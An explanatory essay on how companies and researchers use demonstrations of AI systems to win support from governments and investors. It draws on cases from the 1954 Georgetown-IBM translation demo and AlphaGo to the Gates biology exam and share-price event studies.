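# Public demonstrations of AI as a way to influence governments and investors

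## What counts as a demonstration, and why stage one for officials and investors?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often demonstrate their systems to investors, ministers, civil servants, lawmakers and military buyers, whose decisions affect the companies. Some demonstrations are public, such as launch events that anyone can watch online, while others take place in closed rooms with systems the public cannot use yet. AI researchers have courted sponsors this way since the 1950s, and scientists and inventors did it for centuries before them. The sums have grown. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised up to $40 billion in a single funding round, then the largest ever for a private technology start-up, according to Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*.

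In a demonstration, the organizer shows what a system can do and chooses the task, the conditions and the audience. A showcase release is a product launch or an announcement of a result that a company makes partly to display capability. A private preview shows an unreleased system to selected officials, lawmakers or investors. AI companies gave the White House such previews in 2026. The system shown is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time.

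### Who picks the task, who sees the failures, who can repeat it

Several other events also reveal what a technology can do, and people often confuse them with demonstrations. They differ in who controls them.

| | Who picks the task | Who sees the failures | Who can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A researcher who does not yet know the answer | The researcher, and readers of a full report | Other specialists with the skill and equipment |
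| Benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule) | Whoever wrote the test | Anyone with the full results | Anyone with the problems and access to the model |
| Product launch | The company on the day, customers afterwards | Customers, often within hours | Every customer |
| Accident | Nobody | The people it harms, and investigators | Nobody, at least not exactly |
| Demonstration | The presenter | The presenter | Often only the presenter |

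Much of the suspicion about demonstrations comes from the kind in the bottom row, where a presenter who needed thirty attempts can show only the one that worked. But the rows overlap. Benchmark results become part of a demonstration when a company chooses which scores to present. A company controls a showcase release at first, but loses that control when customers try things that nobody rehearsed. After a private preview, outsiders can do the same only if the system is released, which may be months later or never.

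### The train and the flask

In 1988, the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguished experiments from displays of virtuosity. In his account, the people running an experiment do not know how it will turn out, and specialists may keep arguing about what the result means. People put on a display of virtuosity for outsiders after practising until they are confident of the outcome. Confusion arises when an audience mistakes a display for an experiment.

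One of his cases, retold by Collins and Pinch (2002) in *Crash!*, comes from the British nuclear industry. The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) sent spent nuclear fuel across the country by rail in strong containers called flasks. The public was uneasy about this, so the board had a diesel train hit a flask head-on at 100 miles an hour. Millions of people saw the crash, live or on the news. It wrecked the train, but the flask held. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020) reports that the flask lost only 0.29 of its 100 pounds per square inch of pressure. Sir Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, said on camera that the public had refused to take the experts' word and had insisted "we want to see you actually do it". He said that anyone who still doubted would not be convinced by anything.

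The engineers had good reason to expect that result. Before the crash, they had spent about four years on the problem, run more than a hundred tests on flask components, scale models and other pieces, and dropped a full-sized flask. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *SMASH HIT ! MAGNOX LESSON FOR TODAY*, observe that people remember the crash much better than the programme it belonged to. According to IFLScience's *On July 17 1984 Millions Of People Tuned In*, the crash taught little that ordinary tests could not have taught, and its point was to show the public that the transport was safe. Discover magazine puts the cost of the tests, including the crash, at about £4 million, and reports that the board thought the money well spent because it would quieten protests.

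Collins's distinction is harder to apply in practice. The engineers took instrument readings during the crash and used them to compare the international regulatory tests with a realistic severe accident, so they did learn something. But the crash showed only that one flask had survived one kind of impact, under conditions its owner chose. In the interview that IFLScience quotes, Marshall said that people "shouldn't worry at all about the transport of spent fuel", which also covers fires, other flask designs and human error. That wider claim may well have been true, but the evidence for it would have come from the hundred-odd tests that hardly anyone watched.

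### Theatre, and what changes hands

Staging of this sort is routine in the computer industry. In a 2009 study based on interviews with experienced presenters who sold software to large organisations, Wally Smith described the commercial software demonstration as a "theatre of use". The presenter uses a real product while playing someone at work in an imagined office that already has it, and the audience watches a possible future of people and machines working together. Smith borrowed the idea of a frame, a shared sense of what kind of activity is going on, from the sociologist Erving Goffman. A software demonstration has several frames at once. The program really runs, the working day is make-believe, and the occasion is a sale. A buyer who forgets one of these can leave with the wrong impression even though nothing on the screen was fake.

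Researchers stage similar performances for public funders. *Shifting in and out of context*, an ethnographic study of a government-funded team developing automated video surveillance, describes how the researchers used theatrical techniques to present their work to their funder as ready to apply. Besides showing a device, they were showing that they were the kind of group that produces usable things, which is what the funder wanted to hear.

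*The Demonstration Society*, by Claude Rosental, a sociologist at France's national research centre, takes the widest view, grouping today's product demos with Renaissance theatres of machines, seventeenth-century displays of natural philosophy, magic-lantern shows and military parades. Such events serve to prove, persuade and promote, but Rosental also treats them as exchanges in which alliances and both material and symbolic goods are at stake. This fits a private preview rather well. The company hopes for support, while the official gets early knowledge, a story to tell colleagues and a relationship with people who may matter later, so an invitation can have value even if the system on show is only moderately impressive.

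### How a promise becomes a requirement

A successful demonstration rarely decides anything by itself. Its effect comes from what people expect afterwards, and the sociology of expectations studies how talk about the future changes behaviour in the present. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial, introduced the field. Its central claim is that expectations are "performative". Nerlich (2017) explains that this means people who portray a certain future set off actions now, such as investments, that help bring that future about. Promises matter most early on, and *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) points to the period before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown its practical value and the developers have to keep attracting investment.

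Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how such a promise becomes a requirement, a process they called the promise-requirement cycle. Suppose a laboratory shows a machine doing part of a job and says that the next version will do the rest. A funding agency believes it and makes the full job a goal of its programme. The laboratory now has money and some protection from critics, but it also has to deliver what it promised. Its rivals promised nothing, but they come under the same obligation because sponsors have begun to measure them against the same goal. They respond with demonstrations of their own, which raise the goal again.

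The cycle can come to look like a law of nature. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every couple of years. Chip-makers help keep it true by planning around it, yet calling it a "law" makes it sound inescapable. Joly also describes how options that get no early support become dead ends, whatever their merits, citing ecology-based farming methods that lost out to genetically modified crops.

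Hype means claims or displays that raise expectations beyond what the evidence supports. According to the University of York's *Expectations Network*, early hype in new fields is often vastly out of proportion to what eventually arrives.

### The case of artificial general intelligence

Belsunces Gonçalves applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed definition that usually means a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product arrives and people see what it can do. The paper proposes the term "deep hype" for promises so large and so loosely dated that nobody can check them now, so attention and investment can continue for years. It lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the promise unresolved, including what AGI means, when it will arrive and who will profit.

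Demonstrations are the part of this scheme that an audience can see. According to the paper, AGI seems more credible because of the visible progress of generative AI, which produces text and images. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that larger models perform predictably better. ChatGPT's success then seemed to confirm this to millions of users, and both made the far larger claim about AGI more believable.

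The argument is weak in places. It rests on a selection of public statements, and the paper claims that shifting AGI forecasts often reflect funding cycles without comparing the dates of the forecasts with those of the funding rounds. Some of the forecasts it quotes can be checked after all. In 2011, for example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. The paper also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, which the progress of frontier models since 2025 has made much harder to defend. Its account of how expectations attract money does not depend on that assumption, since an exaggerated promise can attract capital and still come true, perhaps partly because of the capital.

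### What the audiences can give

A developer of frontier models needs things that only a few kinds of people can supply.

- Venture capital firms, shareholders and large technology companies provide capital. The $10 billion partnership that Microsoft announced with OpenAI in January 2023 was meant to bring infrastructure as well as money.
- Cloud companies, utilities and the authorities that approve power stations and data centres control computing power and energy. Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project with backing from large technology companies, also had President Trump's endorsement.
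- Ministries, agencies and armed forces sign contracts, which bring revenue and reassure other buyers.
- Governments can permit, delay or attach conditions to the release of a model. They also write the export rules that determine where companies may sell advanced chips and AI systems.
- Legislators and regulators can make the rules lighter or heavier. A developer does not always want them lighter, since a costly requirement may hurt a smaller competitor more.

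Few officials and investors can judge the technology for themselves. Reading technical reports or commissioning tests takes weeks and some expertise, while a minister may have only forty minutes, which is enough time for a demonstration. A demonstration also tends to leave non-specialists surer than they should be. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says that in science "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the further people are from the work, the more decisively perfect or decisively wrong it looks to them. An official who has watched one clumsy failure may dismiss a real capability with the same misplaced confidence as one who has watched a success and believes everything.

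Fear of falling behind gives officials and investors even less time to doubt what they are shown. The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states, to build the most capable AI first. People who believe in the race will treat a demonstration as news about their own position in it. Joly found the same fear in Europe well before the current boom, in the argument that latecomers to a new technology will have no place left. In the American debate, Belsunces Gonçalves points to analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the military, who compare AGI to nuclear technology and warn of an "arms race" with China. Belsunces Gonçalves sees such talk as a justification for aggressive investment and for letting companies shape the rules. Someone who thinks the rivalry is real would call it prudent planning. On either view, an impressive demonstration strengthens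 the case for spending.

### Genuine and self-serving at once

A demonstration can be both honest and a stunt, as the train crash was. The flask was as strong as it looked, and the board staged the crash to stop the protests.

AI developers show officials the dangers of their systems as well as the uses. Belsunces Gonçalves counts warnings of catastrophe as part of the hype, arguing that they draw attention and let technology leaders appear as guardians of the future. But a developer who sincerely believed in the danger would also go to officials and need something striking to show them, because a bare warning is easy to ignore. The audience cannot tell the two motives apart without internal documents or testimony from people who were involved. Even proof that a company wanted a contract would not establish whether its system can do what the demonstration showed.

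## How did demonstrations win and lose government support before ChatGPT?

The linguist Léon Dostert organized the earliest famous demonstration. Historians can confirm that he wanted government money, and they can work out what his system could do from the records of its rules and dictionary. In 1952, Dostert did not believe that computers could translate.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

Dostert ran an institute at Georgetown University in Washington that trained linguists for government service. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation in June 1952 as a sceptic but was won over. According to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, he decided that the field needed an experiment, "limited in scope but significant in terms of broader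 implications", more than theory. He took the idea to an old friend, Thomas J. Watson of IBM. The company supplied its new 701 computer and a programmer, and Paul Garvin, a linguist at Dostert's institute, worked out the translation rules.

On 7 January 1954, IBM hosted a demonstration of machine translation at its New York headquarters for reporters, scientists and US government officials. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and the computer printed each one in English after six or seven seconds. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the computer translated more than sixty sentences, all of them smoothly.

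The system had 250 dictionary entries (word stems and endings) and six rules. The Russian stem *ugl-* can belong to the word for coal or the word for angle, so the dictionary listed both meanings, with a code that made the machine check the ending that came next. The code for the ending *-ya* selected "coal", and the code for *-a* selected "angle". Under the other rules, the machine similarly checked a neighbouring item, then picked one of two translations, swapped the order of two words or left something out.

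These rules worked because Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences to suit them. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) examines the surviving examples. Most were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, so changing one noun could turn "They produce alcohol out of potatoes" into a sentence about starch. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or joined two clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. A smaller group was about politics, law and military affairs. Reporters mostly quoted these because they seemed to show the machine's range, but Garvin had written dictionary codes specifically to make them translate correctly.

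Members of the Georgetown group always denied that the demonstration was a fraud, and Hutchins largely accepts their defence for the chemistry sentences. With a bigger dictionary the program could have translated many more of them, provided they kept to the same patterns. A bigger dictionary would not have done the same for the general sentences. IBM also disclosed the 250 words and the six rules, and Dostert warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. A demonstration in 1961 was much worse. Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to start her own company, showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda* at a conference in England, but her team refused to try the system on any other text.

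Hutchins thought Dostert chose Russian for political reasons, since Washington was already worried about how little it knew of the Soviet Union. The press release came close to stating this motive when it cited the growing number of Soviet publications and the shortage of people who could read them. Dostert and Garvin gave the New York Times a technical reason. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported them as saying that Russian was difficult, so a system that could handle it could handle anything. Both reasons may have been sincere, but the political one was more likely to interest the officials at the demonstration.

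Dostert predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages. He thought that about a hundred rules would be enough for scientific and technical writing. Cuthbert Hurd, who headed the project at IBM, expected a special translating computer within three to five years. Other researchers in the field objected to conducting science through newspapers and to publicizing an obviously incomplete system.

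### The money came by way of Moscow

Hutchins writes that attracting funds for Georgetown was probably Dostert's more important aim, and that he succeeded. But Georgetown did not receive its first grant until 29 June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration, according to the list of grants in ALPAC (1966), the report of a government advisory committee. The $100,000 grant came through the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supplied $65,000 of it. In the CIA's own record, government support for the project also begins in 1956.

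Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had taken up the idea. Dmitri Panov, a Soviet computing official, visited IBM's headquarters in early 1954 and apparently saw the system at work. Soviet journals explained the six rules in 1955, and by early 1956 Panov's institute had its own small translation program to show. People at the time thought this Soviet interest had prompted the American grant. Dostert also had the advantage of being a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles.

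Hutchins also credits the demonstration with starting research elsewhere, including at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which received an NSF grant of $18,700 in October 1954. This is plausible, but the demonstration's effect is hard to separate from that of earlier interest. MIT had appointed someone to study the subject in 1951, and at the 1952 conference a Defense Department official had said that his department would probably pay for projects. The demonstration most likely expanded and sped up a programme that some officials already wanted.

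ALPAC counted $19.8 million of federal spending on machine translation and related work by 1965, although Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true figure for American translation research was nearer $12 million or $13 million. The committee listed about $1.7 million for Georgetown, most of it from the CIA. A report from the US House of Representatives (1960) still cited the 1954 demonstration as the first success in translating Russian by machine. But Georgetown's newly funded team had already abandoned the 1954 coding after studying it for a few months, and had started again.

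### The demonstration as a yardstick

In April 1964 the agencies funding machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. It reported in 1966 that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the process was slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In a test with physics papers, people who read raw machine output were 21% slower and understood 29% less than those who read a human translation. The committee also found no shortage of translators.

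ALPAC printed recent output from four systems, followed by some of the sentences from 1954, to show how little had improved. It noted that the older sentences were easier to read. One of the newer systems, which descended from Georgetown's research, had translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee wrote that early results on selected text had been "deceptively encouraging".

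The comparison was unfair, as Hutchins argues, because the recent systems were translating unprepared text, while the 1954 system had been given only sentences written to suit it. Still, the committee was judging the field by the field's own best-known success. In Van Lente and Rip's terms, the pioneers' promise had become a requirement that now counted against them. The committee did not accuse them of dishonesty. Pierce (1965), a draft of the report, rejects a commentator's description of the pioneers as "charlatans and crooks".

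Several machine translation projects had already closed before the ALPAC report, which often gets the credit or blame for ending the field all at once. Georgetown's funding had stopped in 1963. A few other projects continued into the 1970s. Even so, Hutchins holds that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and made machine translation something researchers kept quiet about. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions still working on it.

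### The Navy presents its own project

The Navy was already funding Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron when it presented the work to the press in 1958. Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had designed the perceptron, a machine loosely modelled on the brain that could learn to recognise simple patterns. The Office of Naval Research had supported the work since July 1957, according to kube-dojo's *The Perceptron*, which takes the date from Rosenblatt's book. On 7 July 1958, the office held a press conference in Washington, where Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron on an IBM 704 computer.

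The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". *The machine that learned too early* (2026) describes this as a promise that would haunt AI for decades. Rosenblatt made similar claims himself. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he said it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. A program that sorted patterns did not justify these predictions.

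The funding was already a year old, so the press conference cannot have won it, but it may have helped to keep it. The sponsor was presenting a project it had already chosen, and public excitement would have made that choice easier to defend. The work continued, and by June 1960 there was a purpose-built machine, the Mark I Perceptron, to show the press. SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960* lists statements, news articles and a schedule from the 1960 press conference.

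### Demonstrations promised in advance

In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, made future demonstrations part of its argument for a budget. It launched the Strategic Computing programme in October 1983 to advance computing and machine intelligence together. Robert Kahn, who led the agency's computing specialists, preferred to ask for the money largely on the strength of the research, because he thought the research was too uncertain for anyone to predict which applications it would make possible.

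DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to name specific applications. The three main ones were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles. The Good Science Project, drawing on Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, says that naming them is a large part of why Cooper succeeded in selling it to Washington. Cooper apparently knew as well as Kahn did that the outcome was uncertain, but he thought he needed this kind of pitch to get a bigger computing budget.

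The autonomous land vehicle was the easiest of the three applications to show to an outsider. Martin Marietta, a defence contractor, built it in Denver and had given a first road-following demonstration by 1985, which its engineers described in *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985). According to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, the applications were meant to focus the research and to demonstrate its value to military customers.

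These purposes can conflict. A contractor that has to drive along a particular road by a particular date will work on that road first and put off a slower method that might cope with any road. People in the programme evidently felt this conflict. Leighty and Lane, describing a later partnership between DARPA and the Army, present developing technology and showing users something valuable as a dilemma. DARPA concentrated on the technology, while the Army integrated it for demonstrations.

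The causal link between the vehicle's promise and its funding is fairly strong. Washington paid before anyone had seen the vehicle move, and the demonstrations then gave DARPA something to show for the money. The National Academies also credit the vehicle with the next major advance in outdoor robot mobility, and their history treats 1984 to 1991 as its era.

### A congressman beats Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson, a computer system that answered questions asked in ordinary English, beat the two most famous champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Two weeks later IBM took it to a hotel on Capitol Hill to play against members of Congress. Three Democrats and two Republicans took part over three rounds.

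Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, won his round with $8,600 of play money to Watson's $6,200. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, finished third with $1,000. Holt was an unusual lawmaker, a nuclear physicist who had won *Jeopardy!* five times. He suggested to the Associated Press that the computer might have been having "a low-voltage night". Roll Call's *HOH's One-Minute Recess* (2011) reported that his colleague Jared Polis lost to Watson by $15,700.

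Nobody has traced a law, a contract or an appropriation to the evening, but it probably did IBM some good. Members of Congress publicised the event on Twitter, and Roll Call reported that Holt thought the system could be useful in medicine and air traffic control. Those uses are far removed from a quiz, where each question has a short answer and a mistake loses only play money. The event was the sort of exchange that Rosental describes, and it required no decision from anyone. IBM also accepted a risk that Dostert had avoided, because the guests could win. Holt's victory showed the audience that Watson was fallible, which the 1954 demonstration had never done for the 701.

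### AlphaGo and the Korean billion

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play Go, a board game invented in China more than 2,500 years ago. In March 2016 the program played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the greatest living players, and won four. DeepMind picked the game and the opponent, but it could not script his moves, and anyone watching could see the program lose a game.

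Two days after the last game, South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, said that thanks to what Koreans were calling the "AlphaGo shock", "we have learned the importance of AI before it is too ..." Her government pledged almost a billion dollars for AI research and announced a council to recommend an overhaul of the country's research system. Some academics complained about how much of the money was going to industry, according to the journal *Nature*, as quoted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*.

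The evidence for a causal link is stronger here than in the other cases. The president named the match as the reason. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the science ministry's new AI strategy as a response to soaring public attention. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that the government had not paid much attention to AI before the match.

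Ministries rarely design a programme of that size in two days, so officials probably had proposals ready and used the match to get them approved. That same week, the trade paper ETNews called for a joint public and private AI body and mentioned that the government and some companies were already doing research. Despite the funding, analysts in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* judged that South Korea was awash in AI hype and still far behind the United States and China.

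### Was it China's "Sputnik moment"?

In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then widely regarded as the best Go player in the world. Two months later China published a national plan to lead the world in AI. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China, calls the match China's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that stunned Americans in 1957. The comparison has become a standard part of the story, and the order of events makes it plausible at first.

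| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| May 2016 | China releases a three-year "Internet Plus" plan for AI |
| August 2016 | A national science plan launches 15 "megaprojects", none of them devoted to AI |
| May 2017 | The science ministry announces that it will add "AI 2.0" to the megaprojects; AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | Officials complete the national AI plan |
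| 20 July 2017 | China publishes it |

The Ke Jie match came too late to explain China's AI development plan, which was completed only about six weeks after the last game, according to DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The ministry's announcement about "AI 2.0" must also have rested on earlier work, since it came in the same month as the match, according to The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018). The "Internet Plus" plan, which covered robots, self-driving cars and smart homes, was more than a year old by then.

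Lee's claim in Newsweek (2019) that most of China watched Ke lose is doubtful, because the authorities had blocked live coverage, according to Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017). The Axios piece still repeats the Sputnik comparison and credits it to the New York Times.

There is a stronger case that the earlier match in Seoul influenced Chinese policy. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford who studied Chinese AI policy, calls it "a watershed moment" in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*. It was broadcast throughout China, and searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the country's main search engine, jumped afterwards. The "Internet Plus" plan followed about two months later, which is quick but possible for a document involving several ministries. But China's leaders left AI off the list of national priorities in August, five months after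 the match, which they probably wouldn't have done if it had shocked them as Sputnik shocked Washington.

Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese law and governance, offers a less dramatic explanation in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written with Triolo and colleagues. He calls the 2017 plan a legacy of central planning rather than a moonshot, part of the routine by which Chinese development plans produce further plans. The dates fit his account well, but AlphaGo could also have made AI a higher priority between August 2016 and the following spring, and made it easier for officials to argue for more money. The available evidence supports an effect of about that size.

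### Why only one of them ended in a backlash

Some of the governments that reacted most strongly were not the intended audience. Dostert invited American officials, but the Soviet Union built a system first. DeepMind wanted to beat a Go champion, and South Korea responded by promising a large sum to its own researchers and companies. A foreign demonstration gives people who already want a national programme a strong argument for it. Such people existed in most of these cases, so the demonstrations look more influential than they were. Writers add to this impression by remembering the demonstrations that were followed by funding and forgetting most of the others.

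Machine translation suffered the clearest backlash. Its founders had promised results by a certain date, and all later work was judged against the carefully prepared sentences in their demonstration. The government also needed machine translation less than it had seemed to, because human translators were easy to find. AlphaGo's victory was impressive without any forecast, because anyone who knew Go could see what the program had done. But a government that concluded from the victory that its whole economy was at risk was making its own forecast.

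Later technical progress probably mattered more than any of this. AI improved rapidly after 2016, so South Korea and China never had to justify paying for something that did not work. Machine translation improved slowly after 1954, and its sponsors lost patience. Nobody in either audience could have known how quickly the technology would improve.

The sponsors who gave up on machine translation were right that existing systems worked poorly but too pessimistic about the technology's future, since it is now an everyday tool. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, told the committee in the 1960s that existing systems served no useful purpose without human correction. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would become practical some day, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the basic knowledge they needed. The committee printed his letter and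 agreed that the science should continue, but recommended no funding for machine translation itself.

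## Do demonstrations move investors?

Georgetown waited more than two years for its first grant after the 1954 demonstration. A company or a rich individual doesn't need a committee or an appropriation, and can agree to pay within weeks of seeing an impressive demonstration. Private demonstrations to a single backer are therefore a good place to look for a direct effect on funding, especially when the backer later described the occasion or a court case made the emails public.

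### An Atari player, a Dota match and a biology exam

DeepMind had hardly any revenue when Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. It had a strong research team and a program that learned to play old Atari video games using only the picture on the screen and the score. In a December 2013 paper, DeepMind's researchers reported that the program beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games they tried, and an expert human player on three.

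Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, talked about the purchase of DeepMind at the TED conference that March. He played a video of its program and said he was amazed that a single program had learned all these games. He asked the audience to imagine the same kind of intelligence applied to their schedules, which was a big leap from Atari. But Google had not relied on a video when it bought the company. According to *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz's history of the field, Google sent some of its own researchers to London before the deal, and Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, asked to see part of the code. Few government officials could have checked the technology that way. Facebook reportedly wanted DeepMind too, so Google was also competing for scarce researchers.

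OpenAI's first famous demonstration was a match of the video game Dota 2 on 11 August 2017, when its program beat Danil Ishutin, a leading professional, on stage at the game's world championship. The match was one-against-one, although the game is normally played in teams of five, and people at the event soon found odd tactics that beat the program. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and Elon Musk was one of its founders and main donors. After the win, Musk told his co-founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the match "the triggering event", in emails that OpenAI published during its legal fight with him.

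The next step was to create a for-profit company that could raise far more money. The founders had already been discussing this over the summer, so the match affected the timing more than the idea. The match also didn't bring in the money. The talks broke down over who would control the new company, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. A month earlier, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had explained his thinking in an email to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss the AI laboratories while they were competing over the best "game-playing stunt". He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft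 had needed about six months to train a type of model Google already had, and Scott thought Microsoft was years behind.

This email is better evidence than most, because Scott was writing to colleagues and had no reason to flatter OpenAI. It suggests the Dota match did little to persuade Microsoft. Scott took the laboratories seriously after his own engineers struggled to replicate their work. He was also afraid of falling behind Google, which would have been a reason to invest even without a demonstration.

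Gates described a later demonstration in his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high-school students, without being trained specifically for its questions. He expected this to take two or three years. That September, OpenAI showed him the model that became GPT-4, and he watched it answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. It also wrote answers to six open questions, and an outside expert gave the whole exam the top grade. Gates called it one of two demonstrations in his life that had struck him as revolutionary. The other, in 1980, was of a graphical user interface, the windows and icons that most computers now use.

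The Gates exam was a stronger test than most demonstrations because the audience chose the task and an outsider graded the answers. But OpenAI had months to prepare and decided when to come back, and past exam questions circulate online, so the model may have already seen some of the questions or very similar ones. Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI about four months after the exam. Gates had left Microsoft's board in 2020 but still advised the company. By the time of the announcement, Microsoft had been working with OpenAI for more than three years, and ChatGPT had been public for almost two months. The exam probably strengthened a decision that Microsoft had several other reasons to make.

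A demonstration to investors can also be fraudulent, and regulators have brought securities cases over false claims about AI. There is no sign of fraud in the demonstrations described here. Each system could do what the audience saw, and investors were betting on what it would do next.

### How an event study works

Thousands of people trade a company's shares, and few explain why. Economists therefore use an event study, a statistical method that estimates how much of a price change is due to a particular piece of news.

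1. Pick the date on which investors learned the news, and a window of a few days around it.
2. Use several months of earlier prices to work out how the share normally moves with the market.
3. Predict what the share would have done in the window if nothing special had happened.
4. Subtract the prediction from what the share actually did. The difference is the abnormal return.
5. Add up the abnormal returns over the window, and check whether the total is larger than the share's ordinary ups and downs would produce.

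*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which applies the method to announcements by Anthropic, gives the standard formula:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly a company's share responds to the market, and α (alpha) is the share's average daily gain or loss when the market is flat. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2, so the share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. The company then gives a poor demonstration.

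| | Actual return | Market return | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | −7.0% | −1.0% | −1.2% | −5.8% |
| Day 2 | +1.0% | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% |
| Total | | | | −5.4% |

With this method, the estimated effect of the demonstration would be a fall of about 5.4%. That estimate is right only if nothing else happened to the company on those two days and the news had not leaked earlier. It also measures only what investors believed, and they may have been wrong.

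### A bad advertisement and a good chatbot

On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% that day, reducing the company's value by about $100 billion. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell only about 1%, so most of the drop was specific to Alphabet.

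The astronomy mistake in Google's advertisement cannot by itself explain the company's $100 billion loss in market value on 8 February 2023. Microsoft had shown a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology the day before, and Google held an event in Paris on the 8th that many viewers found thin. Investors were probably reconsidering whether Google could defend its search business, and the error gave them a reason to sell. Daily share prices are not detailed enough to separate these causes. By the middle of May the shares were back above their earlier level, so people who sold because of the advertisement had read too much into one demonstration.

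ChatGPT had a much quieter launch on 30 November 2022, and anyone could try it. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, the economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied which companies gained from it. They used AI to score how much of each occupation's work generative AI could do, then used those scores to measure how exposed each company's workforce was. Shares in highly exposed companies rose by about 5% relative to those with low exposure, according to the summary in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). The effect was stronger for companies that owned useful data, and it did not depend on whether they sold AI products. Investors seem to have expected these companies to save on labour or get more out of their staff.

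A study of one launch can mistake the effect of other news for the effect of the launch. On the day ChatGPT came out, the head of the US Federal Reserve signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and shares jumped. Correcting for the overall market removes some of the effect of that news, but companies with many office workers may respond to interest rates differently from other companies.

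Borri and colleagues looked at many more launches. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure how fast AI use was growing from week to week. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices had moved with that growth. Over the five trading days after 29 major releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shares in the top fifth of companies outperformed those in the bottom fifth by 1.7%. After adjustment for other known influences on share prices, the gap was 0.9%, which is only weak evidence of an effect. The gap was smaller after releases by less prominent developers.

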